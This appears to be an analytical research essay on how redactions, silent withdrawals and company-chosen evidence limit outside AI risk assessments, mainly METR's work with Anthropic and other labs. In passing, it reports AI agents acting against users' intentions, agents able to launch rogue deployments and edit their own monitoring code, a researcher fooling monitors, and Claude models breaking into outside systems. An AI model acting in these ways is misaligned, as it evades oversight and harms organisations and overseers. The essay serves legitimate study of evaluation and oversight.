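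METR calls a statement that doesn't give this full assurance "qualified". Auditors use the word similarly when they accept a company's accounts except for a stated problem. A qualified redaction statement would warn readers that the published text omits something the evaluator considered important and could not adequately describe, without having to reveal what it was. Readers would then have good reason to put less weight on the conclusions or to ask the company what it had removed. The threat of such a warning also gives the evaluator leverage, because the company may prefer an honest description of a cut to a warning at the top of the report.

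METR decides what counts as important, which it calls a subjective judgement. In a note to the May report, it said it had mentioned only redactions it considered "highly relevant" to its conclusions about risk, which sounds like a higher bar than "important". It had not mentioned the redaction of several interesting details that supported its key claims. It also admitted that it had been fairly reluctant to challenge redactions, partly to maintain its relationships with the companies.

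Details that support a claim can matter a great deal to someone who doubts it. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence that a company's monitoring works, and the company removes seven. The evaluator has seen all ten, and might consider none of the seven important because losing any one of them wouldn't have changed its conclusion. But a sceptical reader sees only the remaining three. The evaluator should therefore judge the cuts together, and ask whether the published text alone gives a reader good reason to agree.

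The statement also depends on what the evaluator was trying to find out. METR's conclusions about GPT-5 didn't depend on what OpenAI knew on 1 August, so such a statement would not have had to mention that cut. A journalist investigating how OpenAI decided to release the model, though, would have considered the cut important.

Readers can't check how many facts a company removed, whether METR judged their importance correctly, or whether METR gave in too soon on wording. An evaluator that had misjudged an important fact would still publish the same reassuring statement. The statement also doesn't cover sentences that METR left out of its draft to avoid trouble, or evidence that the company never showed METR.

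A second reader with the full text makes such mistakes easier to catch. Anthropic let its internal Stress-Testing Team and its wider technical staff read the redacted passages of the 2025 sabotage report, so many people could have challenged a false reason for a cut. For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also published a review by its own model, Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had fully redacted one incident that the review ranked among the most informative about the model's alignment. The review argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair.

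Claude is not an independent critic of Anthropic, as the review acknowledges, and it wrote the review in 24 minutes. But the criticism went against Anthropic's interest, and Anthropic could publish it without revealing what had happened. Readers now know that the report omits an important incident, but not whether knowing the details would make them more or less worried about the model.

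## Assessing whole companies: approved facts and the right to withdraw

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. None of the four could veto the public report. But each decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and each could have left partway through without the public learning that it had taken part.

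METR called the exercise a pilot. It assessed each company as a whole, including models that customers could not yet use, and designed the process to be repeated periodically instead of at each product launch. In its *Progress Report* (2026), written for donors, METR calls this approach much more promising for assessing misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

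### From internal models to a public report

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. To assess the agents' abilities, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

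METR then wrote a private report for each company. Afterward, each company reviewed its own non-public information and approved what METR could disclose. METR sent all four companies a draft of the public report a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response, some for accuracy and some to add information. The public report was more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

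METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make these deployments very hard to find and shut down.

The report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. Getting facts approved presumably took some of that time, though METR also had a lot to write. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the reassuring half of its conclusion was already going out of date when the public read it.

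Approving facts one at a time can mislead readers even if every approved fact is true. Suppose a company tells METR that its monitoring system checks every action by its programming agents but only one in a hundred by its research agents. The company approves the first fact and withholds the second. If METR publishes the first alone, readers will think the monitoring is better than it is. But METR can leave out the approved fact, or it can add its own judgement that the monitoring as a whole is patchy, since the companies had no power over its conclusions.

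The companies did approve some unflattering facts. Some of the 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions came from public documents and METR's own tests, but companies had reported others to METR privately. Readers can't infer from this number how common such behaviour is, because outsiders don't know how many other incidents the companies saw but didn't report, or reported but didn't approve for publication. METR told its donors that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access had allowed it to put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

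### What METR conceded

METR disclosed its concessions in a note to the executive summary. Besides letting companies withdraw silently, it let them remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It was slow to contest redactions and left out some unflattering claims that had weak support. It also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

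Anonymising a fact deprives the public of less information than removing it. If METR reports that agents at one of four companies can edit the code that monitors them, readers learn that the danger is real and that at least one large developer has allowed it. That is enough for someone who wants to know whether the industry needs rules, but it is little help to a customer choosing between two of the companies or an official deciding which one to contact.

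Avoiding comparisons has a similar drawback, because the company with the best safeguards gets no credit and the company with the worst faces no pressure to catch up. But the four companies compete for customers and staff, and a ranking would have given any company that expected to come last a good reason not to take part.

The policy can also be unfair to a company that volunteers for more scrutiny. METR's progress report describes the companies' monitoring systems as variable in quality and names Anthropic as the company where a METR researcher disabled or fooled them. METR could name Anthropic because one of its employees had started that project separately from the pilot. METR hoped to arrange similar tests at other companies but had none to report from the other three. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was the weakest of the four, when Anthropic may only have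 been the first to let METR attack its monitoring.

Because all of these concessions favour the companies, the public report probably makes each company look a little better than METR's private reports did. METR says it still stands by its claims and conclusions, and nothing in the concessions suggests that it reversed a finding. The concessions are more likely to have affected how bad a given company looks than the conclusion about whether agents across the industry could start a rogue deployment. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

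### The silent exit in numbers

A company could leave the pilot for any reason until it approved non-public information for the report. Approval came after the private reports, so a company could have read METR's findings before deciding whether to stay.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much withdrawals can hide. Suppose 100 companies join an assessment and 20 of them have a serious safety problem. Half of those 20 withdraw before the end. Only 5% of the other 80 withdraw, because their lawyers get nervous or the staff involved are needed elsewhere.

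| | Leave | Stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| No serious problem | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

If the evaluator announces every exit, an announcement raises the probability that the company has a serious problem from 20% to 71%, because ten of the 14 companies that leave have one. If a company leaves silently, and the public never knew that it had joined, the public has no reason to change its 20% estimate.

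The companies that stay are also safer on average than all those that joined, because half of those with problems have withdrawn. Of the 86 that remain, 10 (about 12%) have a serious problem. Readers who assumed the companies in the report were typical of all those that joined would therefore underestimate how common serious problems are.

A company's absence from the report is weak evidence of a serious problem at best. Suppose another 100 companies never joined, for reasons unrelated to safety, and 20 of them also have a serious problem. The public now sees 114 absent companies, of which 30, or 26%, have a problem, which is not much above the starting figure. In the real pilot, xAI and Amazon were both missing from the report. xAI has given METR model access, and METR lists Amazon as a company with which it has piloted risk assessments. There is no sign that either company joined this pilot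 and left, but METR couldn't confirm that neither did without casting suspicion on any company for which it declined to say the same.

The 71% depends heavily on how often companies without a problem leave. If a quarter of them left instead of 5%, an announced exit would raise the probability only to 33%. Nobody knows the real rates, because METR's exercise was the first of its kind and its public report doesn't reveal whether any company dropped out.

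Letting companies withdraw without an announcement gave METR a better chance of getting them to join. In the example, four of the 14 companies that leave have done nothing wrong, but announcing their withdrawal would make each look more likely than not to be hiding something. A cautious company could foresee this and refuse to start, particularly since METR was asking it to share raw chains of thought in a process with "no established template". Four of the most important developers did join and let METR publish. If one of them had stayed out, the public would have lost its contribution. A company that joined but left late would still have had METR's private report and could have acted on it.

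METR doesn't claim that the four companies would have refused to take part without the right to withdraw secretly, so it is hard to say how much that concession helped. It was reasonable for a first attempt but will be harder to defend if it becomes routine. Companies will by then know what an assessment involves, and those that still want that option will increasingly be the ones with something to hide.

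METR could preserve much of the benefit by letting companies leave silently only during the first two weeks, before it had found anything, and announcing any exit after that. A company that already knew of a serious problem could still leave silently then, but it couldn't wait for METR's findings before deciding. Alternatively, METR could publish the number of withdrawals without naming the companies, but this would work poorly in an industry with so few large developers. If only two plausible participants were missing and METR said that one had withdrawn, the probability of a serious problem at each would rise from 20% to about 46% on the example's figures, even though one of them had never joined.

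### What METR depends on

METR says its need for strong working relationships with companies affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller judgements along the way. Money is only a small part of why it needs those relationships. METR says the free tokens it gets from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI support its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. But in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, so it could probably pay for most of its work on public models itself.

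Only the developer can grant access to a model that is not for sale, or to the raw chains of thought and internal records behind it, and only a handful of developers have models worth assessing in this way. If one of them stops inviting METR, METR loses a large share of the companies it could assess, and no donor can make up for that loss. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described this dependence when the work was still informal. Companies had given METR non-public access and computing credits, but not yet the formal arrangements and access commitments that METR thought evaluators needed. Without such commitments, a company can end the relationship by not arranging another assessment.

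A reader of METR's summary of the pilot commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in early 2026, when few people outside the field would have noticed if a company declined an assessment. It became less true after the summer's hacking incidents, when companies wanted outsiders to vouch for them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October, cites an unnamed person who said that Anthropic had recently become more open in its negotiations over what outside reviewers could publish. It also reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who carries out the reviews.

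METR's dependence on Anthropic also didn't stop it from criticising the company's public risk report in November, when, according to KSL, Anthropic planned to go public. METR could have used gentler wording, which suggests it cared about more than being invited back.

Some evaluators worry more about ordinary business ties. In an open letter described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of them argued that evaluators working inside AI companies should not have other significant commercial business with those companies. METR partly meets this standard by refusing payment. But the standard doesn't address the pressure METR describes, which comes from needing companies to grant it access again.

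### Eleven weeks inside one company

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026. Its next risk assessment exercise, from August to October, was narrower and deeper. METR covered only Anthropic and examined whether the company's progress was accelerating, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether any bottleneck was likely to stop it. The report of 5 November was based on this work.

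METR had mostly asked the four companies in the pilot what their agents could do and whether anyone would catch them misbehaving. It could test much of that itself by running the models. It couldn't test how fast Anthropic's research was moving. For that it needed the company's records, and the passages Zvi quotes from METR's report list a remarkable range of them:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents had spent on them;
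- the history of improvements in training methods, and the computing power used for training in each area;
- staff numbers, and which employees Anthropic credited with which advances;
- internal surveys, code output and spending on AI agents over time.

METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews were wide in scope, but the two sides had agreed on that scope beforehand and excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive even for METR. Two Anthropic employees, whom METR believed to be the best informed in the company on this subject, met METR's researchers often, collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR could hardly have made sense of the records without them. But because they helped both choose and interpret the evidence, their view of Anthropic's progress had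 a great deal of influence, even if they were honest.

Anthropic gave METR codenames for its unreleased models that differed from the ones its own staff used, according to The Indian Express. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it presumably also made it harder for METR to tell which model an employee or document was referring to.

The access was valuable because it changed METR's conclusions. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and data on unreleased models raised METR's estimate above that. A German translation of METR's text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains that a marked acceleration would ordinarily be surprising, because research tends to have diminishing returns and progress depends on adding computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on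 the project thought that Anthropic was probably moving about twice as fast, although they still disagreed among themselves. Readers who can't see the evidence can still take into account that it changed the minds of researchers who had not expected this result.

METR was less sure about bottlenecks because its view of them had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and another month of access might have changed it again.

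METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk regardless of what Anthropic redacted, and to disclose whether there were redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. It added a table to the public version to show which important pieces of evidence it could and could not discuss, but said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

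The redactions left some of METR's weaker evidence visible. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work about 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. A critic who rebutted the polls could think they had refuted the case for acceleration without having seen METR's better evidence. METR also estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. It stressed that this figure was very uncertain, but readers have little way to judge the degree of uncertainty.

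METR described its access as unprecedented, which suggests that Anthropic gave it more internal data than any company had in the pilot, but the public saw less of the important evidence. This is partly because a company's research methods are closer to its trade secrets than its agents' behaviour is. Having only one participant also limited what could be published. In the pilot, METR could report a sensitive fact without saying which of four companies it concerned. In the autumn, every fact was obviously about Anthropic, so the only choices were to publish it, make it less specific or delete it. A study of the same question at several companies might have published a range of figures that no single company would have released under its own name.

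### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

That autumn METR was also investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The Indian Express describes this investigation as separate from the report on acceleration. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic distinguished the acceleration work from the company's new programme of embedded evaluators, saying the work had begun well before the programme.

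The agreement on the incidents lets METR look beyond the period in which they happened, unlike OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation. METR has a much narrower subject than in the pilot but more freedom to investigate it, because it starts from particular events and can look for earlier signs of the same behaviour.

The terms for publishing the results are less clear. On 15 October, CNA reported that six METR employees had roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic said that it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could publicly question without revealing the redacted material. It isn't clear from CNA's report whether these terms also cover the inquiry already under way, though it would be odd for Anthropic to give up its veto over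 findings about incidents in one agreement and keep it in another.

| | Four-company pilot | Study of Anthropic's research | Anthropic incident inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 16 February to 16 March | 12 August to 29 October | Under way by early October, for eight weeks unless both sides extend it |
| Main question | Could agents start a rogue deployment and keep it going? | How much is progress accelerating, and is AI the cause? | Why did the models break into real systems? |
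| Main evidence | Tests of internal models, raw chains of thought, companies' answers | Internal research data, about 15 interviews | Transcripts, confidential information from employees |
| Company's power over facts | Each company approves, removes or anonymises its own | Anthropic may redact anything non-public | Narrow redactions that METR may question, if the October terms apply |
| What METR may publish regardless | Its industry-wide conclusions | Its overall conclusions, and whether they rest on redacted evidence | Its findings on the incidents, if the October terms apply |

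Anthropic can't withdraw from this inquiry unnoticed, because the public already knows about it. If no report ever appeared, people would be right to become more suspicious, by the reasoning in the worked example. METR had listed no report on the incidents among its updates up to 5 November, but it is too soon for that to be suspicious.

The time limit gives Anthropic a less visible way to end an investigation. If METR found something troubling in the seventh week and asked for more time, Anthropic could refuse without breaking the agreement. METR would then publish what it had, and readers might think the investigation was complete unless METR could tell them that it had asked to continue.

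## What missing evidence does to a risk assessment

Missing evidence can lead an evaluator to a wrong conclusion, a right conclusion held with more confidence than the evidence supports, or a sound conclusion that nobody outside can check. Suppose a company claims that its monitoring catches 95% of misbehaving AI agents but shows an evaluator only the tests on programming agents. If the monitoring catches only half of misbehaving research agents, an evaluator who accepts the claim is wrong. If it catches 95% of those too, the evaluator is right by luck. If the evaluator saw the tests on both kinds of agent but the company didn't let it publish either set, the conclusion is well founded but readers can't check it.

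In all of these cases the evaluator might publish the same sentence, "The monitoring is effective". If the evaluator was right by luck, people can easily overlook it because nothing goes wrong, yet the evaluator will probably use the same method on the next model.

### Random gaps and chosen gaps

Missing evidence can weaken a risk assessment much more when the company chooses what to leave out than when the omissions are random. Suppose a company has 20 documents about a model, two of which reveal a serious problem, and an evaluator receives ten. If the ten are selected at random, the chance that both revealing documents are left out is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%, so the evaluator will probably find the problem. If the company chooses the ten, the chance of missing both can be 100%.

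The evaluator usually doesn't know how the company chose the ten documents. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking that a serious problem is as likely as not, and then finds no sign of one in them.

| How the company picks the ten | Chance of missing a real problem | Probability of a problem after ten clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24% | 19% |
| 20% chance that it hides bad documents, otherwise at random | 39% | 28% |
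| 50% chance that it hides bad documents, otherwise at random | 62% | 38% |
| Always hides bad documents | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the evaluator has read ten documents and learned nothing about the problem. More documents would not necessarily help, since the company could hand over 18 of the 20 and still hide both. The amount of material a company shares is therefore poor evidence that it has shared what matters.

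A company can also create a one-sided gap in the evidence by accident. Staff tend to send what they can find quickly, which is what they already knew to look for. OpenAI's first transcripts of the Hugging Face attack came from searches for signs of the break-in, so they overrepresented the agents that took part. That selection made the agents look worse, but forwarding only finished, approved test reports will probably make a company look better than it should.

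Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking for a list of all 20 documents and choosing for themselves. If they choose at random, they are likely to find common problems. If ten of the 20 documents showed signs of trouble, a random four would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. But if only two did, the evaluator would need 16 documents to get the chance of missing both below 5%. The evidence of a rare but catastrophic failure may be a single incident report, in which case only a nearly complete search is reassuring.

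### A safe conclusion from a weak survey

METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research show that a risk assessment can reach the right conclusion for inadequate reasons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. The company focused on AI research, partly because it understands that field best. Its models already scored so highly on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests no longer distinguished a capable model from a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

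The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. It gave METR the wording of the questions, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that this result meant very little because the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at one in a thousand.

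Five of the 16 employees had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, it could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it received only summaries of the conversations. The survey's title and introduction also stated that Anthropic would use it to rule a level of danger in or out, and the heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

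Even with better answers, the argument would have been incomplete. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing researchers, for example if AI systems did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment while people chose only the overall direction. Anthropic had also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

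METR published two versions of this review on 8 May. The original assesses Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated version allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The updated version uses no new evidence about the model. METR dropped one significant objection because it expected Anthropic to make clear that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. It dropped a minor one because it expected Anthropic to call the software improvements "modest". Four significant objections and three minor ones remained, and METR's overall conclusion stayed the same.

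METR recommends that readers use the original. Publishing both versions lets a company get credit for correcting a mistake while keeping the mistake on record. METR had also published two versions of its March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, one for the 11 February text and one for the revision Anthropic sent on 3 March. Anthropic had privately given an explanation that answered one of METR's objections, so the second version reflected new information as well as Anthropic's revised wording.

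The main weakness in the February report was its argument, not METR's access. METR rated five of the report's claims and found significant problems with the reasoning behind three, but its updated review did not object to how Anthropic presented the available evidence. Anthropic had also given METR an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster progress, and examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes. This material lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough to settle the matter. METR could not have learned from further documents about the survey whether employees meant 1% or 45%, because Anthropic had never asked them.

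Access still mattered, because METR found several of the flaws by reading the questions. METR also says that without outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some of its objections critical if the answers had not satisfied it.

Part of that outside evidence is that months of public use produced no credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field. This supports METR's conclusion in May, but it could not have justified Anthropic's confidence in February, when the model was just being released. A company that uses a model only internally will never have this kind of evidence.

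Anthropic could have vetoed the review. But it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, so Anthropic could not have quietly withdrawn. METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing, and wants future agreements to let companies redact such reviews but not veto them.

### An estimate just below the line

By August the question had become more urgent. Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before its models reach that point, Anthropic plans to make them harder to steal and to start monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. It therefore matters a lot whether AI is speeding up research by more or less than a factor of two.

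In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

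The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the uncertainty. If a best estimate is just under a threshold and errors are equally likely in either direction, the chance of being over the threshold should be put at a little less than half. Anthropic had a reason to put the chance lower, but it still considered being over the threshold plausible. People who read only the public version could not have known this, and a redaction mark would not have alerted them, because the sentence looked complete.

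METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since a company should cross an early warning threshold before the danger arrives. (METR's October review dealt with a different part of the August report, on "Misalignment in high-stakes settings".)

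Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has said that judging only current risk will probably give an unimportant answer until shortly before the risk becomes severe. Judging whether a company is prepared for later risks would be more useful, but it depends on much more contentious assumptions about the future. An early warning threshold partly avoids this problem because the company commits in advance to what it will do when it crosses the threshold, but this works only if people can tell when the company has crossed it.

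METR had much better access and evidence in the autumn than in the spring. In May it had recommended that Anthropic report leading indicators, such as its algorithmic efficiency over time and its spending on research. For the November study of acceleration, METR received historical data on algorithmic efficiency and the use of AI agents. These records are harder to misread than a staff survey but more valuable to competitors, so the public may see less of an evaluator's evidence as that evidence improves.

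### A conclusion that readers cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic applied that rule consistently, the facts most likely to be missing from the published evidence are those about what is driving its progress, because they would help a rival most. Those facts are presumably also the best evidence that the progress is real, so the public case for acceleration is probably weaker than the one METR saw.

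METR writes that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain, so it was not simply a stronger version of the published evidence. Outside economists or AI researchers might have interpreted the records differently. Readers can't hear that disagreement, and a statement of confidence from METR can't replace it.

Some of METR's reasoning is public. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. This leaves AI as the leading candidate, but it doesn't show how METR arrived at its figure of about 80% for AI's share. Anthropic redacted most of that reasoning.

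NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* lists two ways METR thought it might be overstating the change. The acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figures look better. An outsider could investigate the first possibility by testing public models on messier work, but would need Anthropic's historical records to investigate the second.

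In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This offers some corroboration because he has seen the redacted material. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic clearly stood to lose from the finding, but the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly. McCandlish also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. If that analysis contains data that METR could not publish, readers will be able to check more of METR's work.

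### Private evidence or public facts

Shlegeris's first dilemma is whether an evaluator should use secrets to reach public conclusions or rely only on facts its audience already knows or has clearance to know.

Private evidence is useful because some important questions have no public answer. Anthropic's public August report did not disclose that the company privately thought a more than twofold acceleration was plausible. A company may also tell an evaluator things it would never tell its competitors, so an evaluator that refused all confidential information would know less about the most capable models. Even readers who heavily discount METR's judgement are better informed for having it.

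An evaluator that uses only public information gives up what it could learn from nonpublic sources, but everyone can check its work. Critics can find errors, and experts the evaluator has never met can contribute. The evaluator also doesn't need a company's permission, so the company can't punish a harsh report by withdrawing access. Shlegeris says AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which both rate companies, work this way, as does Redwood's review of how OpenAI trained its models' chains of thought. Detailed technical reviews therefore don't always need nonpublic information. The drawback is that companies choose what to publish, and anything they leave out will also be missing from the evaluator's evidence.

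The choice is less stark in practice because evaluators can publish some private facts without the evidence behind them. Shlegeris doesn't object to a report stating a plain fact that readers can't check, if they only have to trust the evaluator not to lie about it. He distinguishes this from a report that amounts to "based on private facts, things look ok". Readers who learn that Anthropic's private estimate of the acceleration was just below two can decide for themselves whether that is alarming. If METR had written only that the acceleration was "close to concerning", readers would have had to adopt METR's idea of what is concerning. If a company will let an evaluator publish either the fact or the evaluator's judgment of it, but not both, the fact is usually more useful.

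Public facts are often enough to answer questions about a company's published policies or the behaviour of a model on sale, so an evaluator gains little by agreeing to limits on what it can explain. When the questions are about unreleased models or the pace of internal research, the alternative to an assessment that withholds some of its evidence is the company's own account.

### Penalising secrecy or giving a best guess

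The other dilemma arises when a company won't share the evidence. An evaluator can give the company a bad score for secrecy, or estimate the risk as well as possible from the available evidence.

If the evaluator always gives its best guess of the risk, a company with a worse record than outsiders expect does better by saying nothing. Lowering scores for secrecy removes that advantage, but the scores then no longer measure risk, and people who know more than the evaluator will notice. AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible or less useful. A company can exploit such a mistake by telling its employees that the evaluator doesn't know what it is talking about. Shlegeris suspects that stakeholders would be hard to persuade to accept assessments that assume the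 worst, but thinks it plausible that evaluators should try.

An evaluator can discourage secrecy by making a best guess that takes silence into account. Suppose five companies privately know that their true risk scores are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, where higher is worse, and the evaluator gives every silent company the average score of the silent ones. If nobody discloses, each gets 30. The companies at 10 and 20 can improve their scores by disclosing, which raises the average of the remaining three to 40. The company at 30 then discloses, which raises the average to 45, and the one at 40 follows. This process, which economists call unravelling, lets the evaluator infer the last company's score without penalising anyone.

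Treating missing evidence as a sign of risk works only if companies lose little by disclosing it, which often isn't true of evidence about AI security. If disclosure hurts a company as much as 18 extra risk points would, only the safest of the five companies discloses. The other four are each assigned their average score of 35, which is much too harsh for the company at 20. Google's staff may have had this problem in mind, since a company can have both excellent security and good reasons not to describe it.

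Instead of a single score, evaluators could publish a best guess, a range showing how bad things could be given what the company withheld, and a separate judgement of whether the company had a good reason for withholding it. A company that withheld a lot would get a wide range, which it could narrow by sharing more. METR did something similar in May when it agreed that the risk was very low but called Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate, a distinction that a single pass or fail would have hidden.

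### What a financial auditor would write

Financial auditors have standard wording for missing evidence. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, the wording depends on how much the gap could matter. If the possible errors are material (large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts) but confined to one part of the accounts, such as the stock in a single warehouse, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the gap. If the errors could be both material and pervasive, the auditor gives a disclaimer of opinion, declining to say whether the accounts are fair. A disclaimer is not a finding of wrongdoing. An auditor who has the evidence and concludes that the accounts are badly wrong gives an adverse opinion instead.

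An auditor who misses the annual stock count can sometimes establish the figure from other evidence, such as later deliveries and sales. If that works, the audit opinion needs no qualification. METR reasoned in much the same way in its May review, where its own tests and the model's public record made up for a weak survey. Without them, METR would have needed something like a disclaimer of opinion, because the survey was the main support for the whole conclusion, not just part of it.

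The standard is stricter when the company creates the gap. The auditor must ask managers to remove the restriction. If they refuse and the consequences could be pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practicable and legal, or else disclaim an opinion. Auditors generally shouldn't accept a job if they know such a restriction will force them to disclaim. AI evaluators have no equivalent rule, and an evaluator that resigned whenever a company withheld something important would publish few assessments. An evaluator could still adopt the wording of a disclaimer and write that it gives no opinion on whether a company's safeguards work because the company would not let it test them.

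Accountants also do narrow jobs, called agreed-upon procedures engagements, in which they settle the checks with the client beforehand, report what the checks found and give no overall opinion. METR's seven-question inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was closer to this than to an audit. A similar label would have made it harder to mistake the inquiry for an endorsement of OpenAI's safety.

But audit opinions would not have helped much with the November redactions. In an opinion, auditors state whether they saw enough evidence, not whether readers can see enough. Auditors keep their working papers confidential, and investors rarely see the evidence behind an opinion. Investors accept this partly because accounting rules fix what the accounts must contain, regulators inspect the auditors' files, and auditors can lose their licences or face lawsuits for careless work. AI evaluators face few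 comparable checks. If METR issued "unqualified opinions" without them, readers might trust its reports as they trust an audit, without the same reasons to.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Nobody has measured how often AI companies' control over publication changes what evaluators write, because there have been too few assessments and the unedited drafts are private. Better data exist in medicine, where drug companies pay academic researchers to test their products, often own the results, and have written various powers over publication into the trial agreements.

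*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) compared the protocols of 44 trials with the resulting papers. Ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols (91%) constrained the investigators' right to publish. In 22 (50%), the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published papers mentioned these constraints.

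A larger study found much the same. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these protocols, 456 mentioned publication agreements, and 393 of those gave the company a right to disapprove manuscripts or at least to review them. The researchers could read the agreements for 268 published trials, and the papers for 197 of those trials (74%) did not report the agreement. In 25 cases the authors suggested in print that they had faced no constraints, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained some.

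These studies show what rights companies had and how rarely authors disclosed those rights, but not how often companies used them. The figure of 393 also combines the right to read a draft with the much stronger right to block its publication.

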